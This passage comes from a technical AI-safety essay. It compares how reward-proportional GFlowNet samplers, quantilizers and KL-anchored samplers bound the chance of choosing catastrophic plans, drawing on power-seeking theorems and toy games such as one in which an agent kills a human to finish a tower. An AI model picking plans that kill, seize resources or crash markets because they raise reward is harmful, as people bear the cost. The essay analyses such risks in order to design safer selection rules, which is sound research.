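At β = 0, the reward makes no difference, and the sampler draws from the *counting distribution* u, which gives every describable plan the same probability. As β grows, the best plan becomes more likely relative to any plan with a lower reward. In the limit, it gets all the probability, and the sampler becomes a maximizer.

Designers who want better objects have a practical reason to raise β. Bengio and colleagues used β = 4 in one experiment and confirmed that it shifted the molecules toward higher rewards. Whitammer and colleagues settled on β = 3 for generating sequences and tried values from 4 to 16 for molecules. At β = 16, a molecule with a reward of 8 is 65,536 times as likely as one with a reward of 4, so it would be misleading to call the sampler mild just because it samples in proportion to a power of the reward.

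Sampling in proportion to reward also depends on the reward's zero point. A maximizer and a quantilizer use rewards only to rank plans, so adding 100 to every reward does not affect them. For the three trading plans, it would change the unanchored sampler's probabilities to 32.8%, 33.4% and 33.8%, which is almost uniform. Bengio and colleagues rescaled their molecule scores so that most fell between 0 and 10, and a different zero point would have given different sampling probabilities.

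Trajectory balance also requires positive rewards, because its training formula divides by R(x). A designer can add a small constant to avoid zeros, but then every describable plan has some chance of being selected. In Yu's analysis, robustness to noise in the reward depends on the inverse fourth power of the smallest reward. That is a reason to keep the smallest reward well above zero, but raising it moves more probability to worthless plans.

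### Why a single scoring error matters less

The best argument that proportional sampling is mild is that a scoring mistake affects it less than it affects a maximizer. Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable plans with a reward of 1 each, and one catastrophic plan that should get 0 but gets 10. A maximizer picks the catastrophic plan every time. A proportional sampler picks it with a probability of 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the scorer had given it 1.1, the maximizer would still pick it every time, while the sampler would pick it about one time in 900.

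This holds more generally. Let R* be the reward that the designers would have written if they had thought of everything, and R the one they actually wrote. Switching from R* to R changes the probability of any set of plans by at most

(the sum of |R(x) − R*(x)| over all plans) / Z

This is because scoring errors can't shift more weight between plans than the errors add up to. In the example, the total error is 10 and Z is 1,010, so the limit is about 1%, which the sampler reaches. A proportional sampler can therefore tolerate large errors on individual plans as long as the total error is small compared with Z. A maximizer has no such limit, because a tiny error that puts a catastrophic plan first can take it from always choosing well to always choosing the catastrophe.

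That condition is hard to meet because the sum covers every describable plan. Small errors on a vast number of plans could add up to more than the total reward of the good ones, so the argument works best when only one or a few plans are overrated.

A single plan can dominate the sampling if its reward is large enough. Suppose 1,000 ordinary trading plans earn $1 million each and one plan earns $1 billion by crashing the market. A proportional sampler then picks the crash about half the time. A quantilizer has an advantage here because it gives a plan no extra weight for scoring far above its cutoff. Designers of a proportional sampler can get some of the same protection by capping the reward. With a cap of $10 million, the probability of the crash falls to about 1%.

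Raising β quickly removes the protection. In the example with a reward of 10, the probability of choosing the catastrophic plan rises from 1% at β = 1 to 9% at β = 2, 50% at β = 3 and 91% at β = 4. A high β, which makes a molecule generator more useful, would therefore make this sampler behave almost like a maximizer.

Proportional sampling can also find plans people would almost never think of. A quantilizer's cap limits how often it picks such plans, however high their rewards, while an unanchored sampler has no such cap. In the forum post *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Steven Byrnes predicts that designers will loosen a similar restriction, a penalty for leaving familiar territory, once they are disappointed by the lack of new ideas. If he is right, a rule that stays mild without D would be valuable. But without the cap, catastrophic plans can also become millions of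 times more likely than they are under D.

### Varied candidates for a later test

Bengio and colleagues, who introduced GFlowNets, had a different reason for spreading probability. In drug discovery, the reward is a cheap substitute for more expensive tests. Their reward came from a network that predicts the result of a docking simulation, which estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein. The simulation is a proxy for experiments on cells or mice, and a cell experiment is itself a proxy for a clinical trial. Laboratories can test many molecules at once, so they benefit from a batch of candidates that differ from one another.

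Suppose molecules come in families with a common chemical core, and each high-scoring family has an independent 20% chance of passing the next test. If molecules from the same family pass or fail together, a batch of ten close relatives has a 20% chance of containing a success. A batch of ten molecules from ten different families has a chance of 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. After testing a batch, the laboratory can retrain the scorer on the results and ask for another. A system that maximizes reward tends to supply batches of close relatives. Bengio and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning often concentrated on one or very few good molecules.

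The benefit of variety depends on testing the candidates later. Variety makes at least one success more likely, but each molecule in the example still has an 80% chance of failing. This does little harm in a laboratory, where researchers can discard the failures. A system that carries out the first plan it draws has no chance to reject a bad one, and variety doesn't make that plan more reliable.

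The reward in the molecule experiments measured only predicted binding, and Bengio and colleagues note that realistic drug design would have to consider toxicity as well. A GFlowNet trained on this reward could propose ten very different molecules that are all toxic, which chemists would have to catch in later tests. The paper presents the method as a way to find varied candidates efficiently and does not claim that it is a safe way to choose actions.

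### Sampling beliefs and sampling plans

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote both of the GFlowNet papers above, has also proposed designs for safe AI that sample theories about the world rather than plans. His 2023 essay *AI Scientists* describes a system that reads data and generates theories to explain it. The system draws each theory according to its *posterior* probability, which is how likely the theory is given the data. Bengio includes two papers on GFlowNets among his examples of networks that approximate such calculations.

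Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

Bayes' rule gives a theory's posterior probability as P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data), which has the same form as R(x)/Z. If the reward is the numerator, then Z is P(data), and a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples each theory with its posterior probability. Proportional sampling is right for theories because probability theory requires these proportions, but no comparable rule requires a system to choose plans in proportion to their rewards.

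The formula for beliefs also contains a *prior*, P(theory), which is the probability of a theory before anyone looks at the data. Priors usually favor simple theories. Suppose one simple theory has a prior of 1/2, a thousand complicated ones share the other half, and all of them fit the data equally well. The simple theory's posterior is then still 1/2. If the reward measured only how well a theory fits, the simple theory would have a probability of 1/1,001, and the complicated ones would share the rest. The unanchored sampler resembles the second case because nothing in its formula compensates for a large number of plans of one kind.

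Designers could add a prior over plans by treating success as an observation and asking which plan probably led to it:

P(plan | success) = P(success | plan) × P(plan) / P(success)

P(plan) is now the distribution of plans that people would have made anyway, like D in a quantilizer. Leaving P(plan) out of the formula amounts to using the counting distribution u as the prior, which assumes that every describable plan is equally likely.

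Data also corrects mistakes about theories in a way that it doesn't for plans. If a false theory gives each observation half the probability that the true one does, 20 independent observations reduce its weight relative to the true theory by a factor of about a million. An overrated plan keeps its high score until someone tests it or corrects the reward, and if the plan is catastrophic, the first real test may reveal the mistake too late.

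Errors that survive also do less damage in beliefs than in plans. The system predicts by averaging over its theories, so a false theory with a weight of 2% can change a predicted probability by at most about two percentage points. Plans cannot be averaged this way because the system carries out only one. If a catastrophic plan has a probability of 2%, the system will carry it out in full one time in fifty.

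Keeping a variety of theories can even prevent a catastrophe. Bengio argues that many theories will fit any set of data, and that a system relying on only one of them may be confidently wrong. He proposes rejecting an action if the probability of major harm, averaged over all the theories, is above a tiny threshold. If a theory with a weight of 2% predicts that an action will certainly crash the market, the average is at least 2%, so a threshold of 0.1% would block the action. Sampling from a variety of plans doesn't give this protection, because the good plans a system could have drawn don't prevent it from carrying out a bad one it did draw.

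Bengio considers the theory generator the safest kind of AI because it has no goals and makes no plans. In his proposal, a separate network answers questions such as how to achieve a goal, and its answers could direct actions in the world. He never says that this network would be safe if it chose plans in proportion to reward.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, develop a similar design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They argue that the system is safe because it explains the world and does not act in it, although people could use its estimates to check the actions of other AI systems. They also argue that more computing power makes it safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computing brings it closer to that solution.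 A GFlowNet that samples plans also has a single target, R(x)/Z. But if the reward overrates some plans, more computing brings the GFlowNet closer to a target that gives those plans too much probability.

### A suggestion on a forum

A commenter under Byrnes's post suggested GFlowNets as a safer way to choose actions. Byrnes argues in the post that reinforcement learning and search tend to produce ruthless agents because they maximize whatever the reward code specifies, including in ways its programmers never intended. The commenter pointed to research on fine-tuning language models with a GFlowNet objective, and argued that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both collapse onto a few outputs because each maximizes something. In the commenter's view, matching a whole distribution preserves more of its structure, so it might avoid the extreme cases in which the reward is badly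 wrong. But the commenter noted that it could instead expose the system to many more outputs close to those extremes.

Byrnes replied that he didn't know much about GFlowNets and that the research seemed specific to language models, which his post had set aside. The exchange ended there, but two points in his post help in judging the suggestion.

Byrnes describes how images that maximize a learned classifier's score turn into bizarre patterns. A GFlowNet trained on that score would not produce only the most extreme image, which supports the commenter's hope. But it would still sample each bizarre image in proportion to its high score, as the commenter feared. An image generator trained on photographs mostly avoids such images because it learns from the photographs what ordinary images look like. The photographs serve as a trusted distribution, which the classifier's score alone cannot provide.

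Byrnes also responds to the objection that real systems never maximize perfectly. He thinks the danger comes from a lack of concern for people, so an AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. Similarly, if a reward ignores human welfare, sampling in proportion to it gives varied plans that were all scored without regard to human welfare. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI with mixed goals still searches for the most effective way to achieve them, whereas a proportional sampler may well draw an ordinary plan that harms nobody. How often it does so depends on ordinary plans' share of the total reward.

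## What proportional sampling guarantees without a trusted distribution

The formula R(x)/Z implies a limit on P(C) for the unanchored sampler. But the limit depends on the fraction of all describable plans that are catastrophic, and designers can't learn anything about that fraction from the behavior of careful people.

Suppose there are N describable plans. The counting distribution u gives each one a probability of 1/N, so u(C) is the fraction of them that are catastrophic. Let R_C be the average reward of the plans in C and R_mean the average reward of all plans. The plans in C then have a total reward of N × u(C) × R_C, while Z is N × R_mean. Dividing one by the other gives

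P(C) = u(C) × R_C / R_mean

No average can exceed the highest reward, R_max, so

P(C) ≤ u(C) × R_max / R_mean

If ten plans in a million are catastrophic and the highest reward is ten times the average, the sampler picks a catastrophic plan at most one time in ten thousand. This limit has the same form as the quantilizer's, D(C)/q, with u in place of D and R_max/R_mean in place of 1/q. Designers choose q, but R_max/R_mean depends on how the rewards are spread.

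The larger difference is between u(C) and D(C). A bank that has watched careful traders for decades has some evidence that D(C) is small, but none that u(C) is small, because nearly all describable plans are strings that nobody has read.

u(C) is probably tiny, since a random string of words is almost always nonsense and a robot that receives random motor commands just twitches on the floor. But that doesn't guarantee a small P(C), because nonsense plans also lower R_mean. Suppose one describable plan in 10^12 accomplishes anything, and one in a hundred of those is catastrophic. Then u(C) is 10^-14. If nonsense earns nothing and every working plan earns 1, R_mean is only 10^-12, so P(C) is 1%. Reviewers who read a billion random plans would probably not find even one that works.

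Giving nonsense plans a small reward makes the sampler safer but almost useless. If each nonsense plan earns a billionth of the reward of a working plan, nonsense plans together earn about a thousand times as much as working plans. The chances of a catastrophe and of getting a working plan then fall to 0.001% and 0.1%, respectively.

### The sampler's anchor

Designers often keep a system close to a trusted distribution by subtracting a KL penalty from its reward. The unanchored sampler turns out to solve a problem of the same kind, with u as the distribution it stays close to. Write KL(P‖u) for the KL divergence of a rule P from u. If all rewards are positive, then for every rule P

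E_P[log R] − KL(P‖u) = log R_mean − KL(P‖R/Z)

KL(P‖u) is the average of log(N × P(x)) under P, so the left side is the average of log(R(x)/(N × P(x))) under P. Writing R(x) as Z times R(x)/Z shows that this average equals log(Z/N), which is log R_mean, minus KL(P‖R/Z). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the left side is largest when P is R/Z.

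The three trading plans with rewards of 1, 3 and 4 show the trade-off:

| Rule | Average log reward | KL divergence from u | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick uniformly | 0.828 | 0 | 0.828 |
| Unanchored sampler | 1.105 | 0.124 | 0.981 |
| Maximizer | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0.288 |

The name "unanchored" is therefore slightly misleading, because the sampler is anchored to a distribution, though one that nobody has reason to trust. The penalty discourages the sampler from concentrating on a few plans, and it gives a careful trader's plan and a random string the same starting weight.

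Researchers who train GFlowNets know this identity as a form of *entropy-regularized reinforcement learning*, which adds a bonus for random choices to the reward. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) describe the aim of this method as maximizing return while staying close to a uniform policy. They prove that, with suitable rewards for the intermediate steps, the best policy is exactly the one a GFlowNet is trained to learn.

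The sampler is mild because its training objective includes a term that rewards randomness. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) points out that without this term, when the only reward comes at the end, the best policy is to pick the plan with the highest reward. A designer who leaves the term out by mistake therefore builds a maximizer. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues think PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did poorly in Bengio and colleagues' first GFlowNet paper because it was optimizing this wrong objective.

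Imperfect training weakens the limit further. Tiapkin and colleagues show that if a trained policy falls short of the best possible objective by some amount, the KL divergence of its distribution over finished plans from R/Z is at most that amount. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability it gives any set of plans then differs from the probability under R/Z by at most the square root of half the shortfall. A shortfall of 0.02 nats allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing an error of at most one in ten thousand requires a shortfall of no more than 0.00000002 nats. Even a perfectly trained sampler would still have u as its anchor.

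### Counting plans and counting routes

Plain entropy-regularized reinforcement learning treats each route to a plan as a separate plan, a mistake the backward policy is meant to prevent. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that this method samples each plan x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. The anchor distribution then gives every route the same probability, which favors plans with many parts because they tend to have more routes.

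The correction adds log P_B, the logarithm of the backward policy's probability, to the reward for each step. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) proves that this restores R/Z for any backward policy. The correction makes u over finished plans the anchor again, but it can't make that anchor trustworthy.

### Three ways the probability of catastrophe can grow

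P(C) is C's share of the total reward, so it rises when C contains more plans, even if no single plan's reward increases. A toy game by Thomas Kwa, in the 2024 forum post *The murderous shortcut*, gives a reason to expect many catastrophic variants. An agent has to place N bricks in a row with a human nearby. At each step it can place a normal brick, place a wobbly brick, do nothing, or press a button that kills the human and places a normal brick. The human is clumsy and will knock over the tower if the agent places a wobbly brick while the human is alive.

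Suppose the agent has exactly N steps and earns 1 for a finished tower and 0 otherwise. The only successful plan that spares the human places a normal brick at every step. Once the agent has pressed the button, three of the four actions work at every later step, so there are (3^N − 1)/2 successful plans in which the human dies. With two bricks there are four such plans, so the unanchored sampler kills the human 80% of the time. With ten bricks there are 29,524, and it does so 99.997% of the time. Killing the human earns no extra reward, but it removes an obstacle and so leaves more ways to succeed.

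Kwa also considers a version in which wobbly bricks are harmless. Pressing the button then opens up no new options, and the danger grows far more slowly. So the game shows that harmful plans can outnumber safe ones when a harmful act makes many other actions workable, but not that they do so in general. Kwa expects acts such as an AI copying itself onto a thousand servers to have this effect.

Rob Bensinger makes a broader claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Suppose someone picked a random plan from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, giving more weight to shorter plans. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Acquiring resources and removing threats helps with almost any hard task, so successful plans would tend to include such steps. One objection is that a plan to take over the world first may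 take longer to describe, so favoring short plans could cancel the effect of there being more plans of this kind.

Alexander Turner replies in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that a claim about "most" successful plans depends on a distribution over plans, and that choosing one means assuming something about how the AI selects them. An AI that strongly dislikes lying will settle on different plans from one that doesn't. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger lies in the set of plans alone, but it doesn't show that the unanchored sampler is safe, because the sampler's formula already specifies how it selects plans. If all successful plans earn similar rewards and failures earn nothing, it picks almost uniformly among the successful ones, so the danger depends on which plans are in that set.

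The sampler can also pick a single plan most of the time if that plan's reward is large enough, as in the earlier example of a crash that earns $1 billion. In the formula, such a reward raises R_C and leaves u(C) unchanged. The sampler picks a catastrophic plan with reward r with probability r/(r + G), where G is the total reward of all the other plans, so the probability is above one half when r exceeds G. A cap on rewards prevents a single plan from dominating the sampling, but it doesn't prevent a large number of plans that all earn the capped amount from doing so together.

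Finally, the sampler can pick plans that D never produces. These plans have probability zero under D, so the density ratio is infinite and no limit in terms of D applies. Carey's Theorem 6b shows that expected harm can then be arbitrarily large. If a rule sometimes picks such a plan, an adversary can give that plan a hidden cost of m and every other plan a hidden cost of zero. People never choose the plan, so D's average hidden cost is zero however large m is, and observing people would not reveal the danger. The rule's expected hidden cost is m times the probability that it picks the plan, which grows without limit as m does. For example, if that probability is one in a billion and m is a trillion, the expected hidden cost is 1,000.

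The theorem assumes that a single plan can do unlimited harm. If no plan can do more harm than M, the expected harm from plans outside D is at most M times the chance of picking such a plan. For the unanchored sampler, that chance may be close to 1. Suppose people might write 10^20 of the roughly 10^47 possible ten-word plans, and each of those earns a reward of 1,000 while the rest earn 0.001 each. About one in 10^21 of the sampler's picks would then be a plan people might write.

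### A worked comparison

A small example separates the effect of the distribution from the effect of ranking. Suppose there are 1,000 plans of three kinds:

| Kind of plan | Number | Reward of each | Total probability under D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Good | 99 | 5 | 0.099999 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 10 | 0.000001 |

Four rules choose from these plans. Two are quantilizers with q = 0.1, one using D and the other using u. The other two are the unanchored sampler and an anchored sampler that weights D by reward, so that it picks each plan in proportion to D(x)R(x). In one variation, the catastrophic plan comes in 1,000 versions that share its original probability under D and earn 10 each. In another, there is still one catastrophic plan, but its reward is 10,000. The chance of catastrophe is:

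| Rule | Base case | 1,000 catastrophic versions | One catastrophic plan with reward 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer on D | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Sampler weighted by D | 0.0007% | 0.0007% | 0.71% |
| Quantilizer on u | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Unanchored sampler | 0.71% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

In the base case, the good and catastrophic plans together make up exactly the top tenth of D, so the quantilizer on D multiplies the catastrophic plan's probability by ten, from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. The top tenth of u is a hundred plans, one of them catastrophic, so the quantilizer on u chooses the catastrophic plan with probability 1%. For the unanchored sampler, the total reward is 900 + 495 + 10 = 1,405, so that probability is 10/1,405, or 0.71%. The sampler is therefore slightly safer than a quantilizer that uses the same counting distribution, u. Using D instead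 of u makes either rule about a thousand times safer.

With 1,000 catastrophic versions, there are 1,999 plans. The top tenth of u is about 200 plans, all of them catastrophic. The unanchored sampler does a little better because the good and ordinary plans still have a combined reward of 1,395, compared with 10,000 for the catastrophic plans. Neither rule that uses D is affected, because the catastrophic versions split one small probability between them.

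A reward of 10,000 has the opposite pattern. It doesn't change what either quantilizer does, because the plan already ranked first, but it does change both samplers' probabilities. The sampler weighted by D becomes about a thousand times more likely to pick the catastrophe, but still picks it less than 1% of the time because the initial probability was so low.

A trusted distribution therefore protects against catastrophic plans being numerous, and ranking protects against their rewards being large. Of the four rules, only the quantilizer on D has both protections, and the unanchored sampler has neither.

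However, a trusted distribution protects against a large number of harmful plans only if it produces successful plans often enough for a quantilizer with a moderate q to select them. In the second half of Kwa's game, safety training has made the agent press the button with a probability of only 10^-20 at each step. The agent places a normal brick a quarter of the time, places a wobbly brick a quarter of the time, and otherwise does nothing. This behavior serves as D. A random sequence almost never contains a button press, but it almost never builds a tall tower either. Kwa calculates that more than 99% of the sequences that complete a tower of 75 bricks include killing the human. A quantilizer strict enough to choose only successful sequences would need such a small q that the bound D(C)/q would be far above 1.

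### How rewording changes the answer

The number of catastrophic plans depends on the language in which the system describes its plans. Suppose the catastrophic plan in the base case includes a form with ten yes-or-no boxes that have no effect. The system then counts it as 1,024 plans, and the unanchored sampler picks one of them 88% of the time, up from 0.71%. If instead every plan except the catastrophic one includes the form, the chance falls to 0.0007%. The available actions, their consequences and their rewards are the same in all three cases.

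The rules that use D don't have this problem, provided that D describes what people do. If traders fill in the boxes at random, the 1,024 versions share the probability that the single plan had before. A designer can get the same effect for the unanchored sampler by grouping equivalent plans and counting each group once, but has to decide which differences matter. Two plans to buy wheat a second apart might be equivalent, or the delay might determine who trades first. Merging some plans and splitting others amounts to choosing a distribution over outcomes, so the designer still needs one that people can trust.

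Allowing longer plans causes similar trouble. Suppose a system carries out the first instruction in a text, which can be up to some maximum length, and ignores the rest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an eight-word instruction has about 2.5 billion times as many padded versions as a ten-word one, because it leaves room for two more arbitrary words. An instruction's length then affects its probability far more than any plausible difference in reward. If padding isn't possible, longer texts are favored instead, since there are 50,000 times as many eleven-word texts as ten-word ones. In Kwa's game, increasing the maximum tower height from two bricks to five raises the unanchored sampler's chance of killing the human from 80% to 99.2%.

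If texts have no maximum length, the rule may be undefined. When every text earns at least some small fixed reward, the total Z is infinite, so R(x)/Z does not define a probability distribution. Designers can fix this by making the reward shrink with length, but the rate is another arbitrary choice that affects P(C).

### Rules that look only at rewards

Quantilizers that use u are also exposed to large numbers of catastrophic plans, so the weakness isn't unique to proportional sampling. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a theorem that covers both rules and several others.

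Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 1, which can be assigned in six ways. When death has the reward of 10, the unanchored sampler survives 37.5% of the time. When death has 5, it survives about 69% of the time, and when death has 1, about 94%. Each case accounts for two of the six assignments, so survival is likelier than death in four of them. This is because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and most assignments give those two more total reward than death.

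The general theorem applies to all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the outcomes. If one group of outcomes contains n copies of another, then the shuffles in which a rule favors the larger group outnumber those in which it favors the smaller one by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizers, satisficers, rules that keep the best of k random draws, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and softmax choosers, which pick each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. The unanchored sampler is a softmax chooser with utility log R(x), so the theorem covers it. The theorem also holds for any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

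Averaged over all six assignments, the sampler survives two thirds of the time, which is the share of outcomes in which the player survives. The same is true of any rule that depends only on rewards and treats outcomes with equal rewards alike. Over all shuffles, each outcome receives each reward equally often, so each has the same average probability, and the average of P(C) is u(C). Making the rule milder changes how much P(C) varies between shuffles but can't lower its average. This averaging result doesn't apply to a quantilizer that uses D, because the probabilities in D don't change when the rewards are shuffled, and its limit of D(C)/q holds for every shuffle.

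Turner and Tadepalli interpret the theorem as a warning about power-seeking. Staying alive and keeping options open make more outcomes reachable, so many kinds of rules will tend to do both. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and that the result is no cause for concern if the AI's goals match human interests. A carefully designed reward is also very different from a random shuffle.

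Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this family fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Power may be useful for many goals without an agent pursuing it at any cost. Thorstad would find money useful, but wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. And most agents that do pursue power want far less of it than permanent control over everyone. This is a fair criticism of the step from power to catastrophe, because a large set of outcomes that require survival needn't contain many catastrophes. Pac-Man, for example, harms nobody by staying alive. But the theorem's lesson for the unanchored sampler still holds, which is that rules that depend only on rewards tend to favor whichever set of outcomes is larger.

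### A quantilizer over all strategies as a limited maximizer

Critics of quantilizers on AI safety forums have argued that a quantilizer over all possible strategies is practically the same as a maximizer that can output only about log2(1/q) bits. If q is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, or fewer than three characters of ordinary text.

Suppose strategies are long random strings of bits, and a string can begin with a short program that tells the system to ignore the rest. The best n-bit program then appears at the start of about 2^-n of all strings, so every strategy in the top 2^-n must score at least as well as that program. A quantilizer with q = 2^-n samples from this top fraction, so it does at least as well as the best n-bit maximizer.

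The other half uses a numbered list of strategies from a pseudo-random generator. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top 2^-n fraction, so the first of these probably has a number near 2^n, which takes about n bits to write down. A maximizer with slightly more than n bits can match the quantilizer by using the instruction "carry out strategy number m". The two are therefore equivalent up to a fixed number of extra bits.

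A quantilizer on u is safe only from catastrophes that are considerably harder to specify than success. Suppose a useful plan takes 1,000 bits to specify, so that q has to be about 2^-1000. If the catastrophic plans together make up 2^-1020 of all strategies, the limit u(C)/q on the chance of catastrophe is 2^-20, or about one in a million. If they make up 2^-980, the limit is far above 1 and gives no protection. The unanchored sampler has the same limitation. To succeed half the time when useful plans make up 2^-1000 of all strategies, it needs those plans to earn an average of 2^999 times R_mean. With a reward of that range, a catastrophic plan can also become 2^999 times more likely.

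Suppose instead that the base distribution is human behavior, and that people steering a robot by joystick manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer that picks from the best quarter of their attempts would succeed every time, if the reward recognizes coffee. It needs only 2 bits of selection because the people supply the rest of the plan. Using their behavior also limits the risk of harm, since the robot is at most four times as likely as they are to do any given thing.

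### When the limit is useful

The unanchored sampler's limit is still useful in some cases, most clearly when the reward is bounded and the list of plans is short, with few catastrophic ones. Suppose engineers have written 1,000 plans for a factory, every plan earns between 1 and 10, and a review gives good reason to believe that at most one is catastrophic. If so, the sampler picks a catastrophic plan at most 10/1,009 of the time, or about 1%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about ten million acceptable plans for each catastrophic one.

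In this case u is the uniform distribution over a list that people have written and checked, so it is a trusted distribution. The evidence that u(C) is small comes from the engineers, as it would for a quantilizer, which could use the same list. The sampler's limit would fail if the system could add its own plans.

The sampler can also tolerate a large number of catastrophic plans if they earn almost nothing. If no plan in C earns more than δ, then

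P(C) ≤ u(C) × δ / R_mean ≤ δ / R_mean

In the worked example, giving each of the 1,000 catastrophic versions a reward of 0.001 brings their combined reward to 1 and reduces the chance of picking one from 87.8% to 0.07%. The last part of the inequality doesn't involve u(C), so designers wouldn't need to know how many catastrophic plans there are, but they would need a reward that is very low for nearly all of them.

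Language models offer some hope of this. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. The model refused on moral grounds, even though that goal didn't rule it out. A reward based on such a model would probably give a plan like that a low score. But a model that rejects an obvious atrocity in conversation may still miss one spread over the thousand steps of a trading plan.

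The rewards for catastrophic plans also have to be extremely low when there are many plans, but they can't be zero because trajectory balance requires positive rewards. If one in 10^12 of the 10^47 ten-word plans is catastrophic and each has a reward of one millionth, their total reward is 10^29. The acceptable plans' total would then have to be 10^33 to keep P(C) at one in ten thousand. If the reward does put every catastrophic plan near zero, a maximizer would avoid them too, as long as at least one acceptable plan scores higher.

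## Weighting a trusted distribution by reward

An anchored sampler takes each plan's probability under D and multiplies it by a weight that rises with the plan's reward. If w(x) is the weight of plan x and E_D[w] is the average weight under D, then

P(x)/D(x) = w(x) / E_D[w]

The chance of catastrophe depends on how far the weights of catastrophic plans exceed the average weight. Designers of an anchored sampler can't set the largest density ratio directly, because it depends on the rewards and on the formula that turns them into weights.

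### How large the density ratio can get

The simplest weight is the reward itself, which gives the sampler D(x)R(x). No reward exceeds R_max, so

P(C) ≤ D(C) × R_max / E_D[R]

No plan can be more than R_max/E_D[R] times as likely as it is under D, which is the unanchored sampler's limit with D in place of u. Designers can estimate E_D[R] by scoring a sample of plans from D and set R_max by capping the reward, so they can estimate the limit before the system picks a plan. In the worked example with 1,000 plans, the highest reward is 10 and the average under D is 1.4, so no plan is more than about 7.1 times as likely as it is under D. Cubing the rewards before weighting raises the largest ratio to about 75.

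The other common weight is exponential, and it comes from the standard way of fine-tuning language models on human preferences. The system maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from D:

E_P[R] − (1/β) × KL(P‖D)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Differentiating the objective with respect to each plan's probability and setting the result to zero gives log P(x) = log D(x) + βR(x) + a constant. The optimum is therefore D(x)exp(βR(x)), normalized, and a weaker penalty means a larger β. Since the average weight is at least exp(βR_min), the density ratio is at most

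exp(β(R_max − R_min))

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 2.3, this limit is 10, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer. At β = 20 it is about 485 million. A KL penalty can therefore restore a firm limit on P(C), but only if the reward is bounded and the penalty is strong compared with the range of rewards.

Adding 100 to every reward changes the sampling probabilities under D·R, but doubling every reward doesn't. The opposite is true under D·exp(βR).

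### Conditioning on success

If R(x) is the probability that plan x reaches some goal, D·R is the formula for P(plan | success) with D as the prior. A system with a reliable simulator could sample this way by drawing plans from D and discarding the ones that fail. E_D[R] is then P_D(success), the chance that a plan drawn from D succeeds, and no probability exceeds 1, so the density ratio is at most

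1 / P_D(success)

If careful engineers reach the goal half the time, conditioning on success at most doubles any plan's probability. If they reach it once in a million tries, a plan can become a million times more likely, and a D(C) of one in a million gives no protection.

Under this sampler, P(C) is the share of successful draws from D that are catastrophic. Suppose ordinary plans succeed once in a million draws, and one draw in ten million is a catastrophic plan that always succeeds. D then produces one catastrophic success for every ten ordinary ones, so the sampler picks a catastrophic plan about 9% of the time. In Kwa's tower game, where the agent almost never presses the button but also almost never finishes 75 bricks, the share is above 99%.

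No other way of choosing among D's plans can guarantee success with a lower ratio. Suppose each plan either always works or never does. A rule that always succeeds must put all its probability on the working plans. Their total probability under D is P_D(success), so the rule must make at least one of them at least 1/P_D(success) times as likely as it is under D. The sampler achieves exactly this ratio, and so does a quantilizer with q = P_D(success), because in this case they are the same rule. If a designer sets a lower cap k, the system will succeed at most k × P_D(success) of the time. Jermyn's complaint that quantilizers gain capability only as fast as they lose safety therefore applies to anchored samplers too.

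### What a divergence budget guarantees

Training methods usually limit an average measure of distance from D rather than the largest density ratio. How much protection this gives depends on the measure. Suppose D(C) is one in a million and designers let a rule move as far from D as a 0.1-quantilizer does. If no ties occur at the cut, every plan that quantilizer can pick is 10 times as likely as under D. Its KL divergence from D is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Its *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average density ratio under the rule minus 1, is 9. Its *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give any set of plans, is 0.9.

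To find what a KL budget guarantees, sort the plans into those in C and those outside it. Merging plans into groups can never increase a KL divergence. With p for P(C) and d for D(C),

KL(P‖D) ≥ p log(p/d) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − d)) ≥ p log(1/d) − log 2

The last step holds because the entropy of a two-way choice is at most log 2. Rearranging gives

P(C) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/D(C))

which is (2.30 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 22%. This is close to the worst that can happen, since a rule that simply shifts probability into C can reach about 20% on the same budget.

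The same grouping for chi-squared gives (p − d)² ≤ χ² × d(1 − d), so P(C) is at most about 0.3%. The four budgets compare as follows:

| Budget that a 0.1-quantilizer just meets | Limit on P(C) when D(C) is one in a million |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.9 | 90% |
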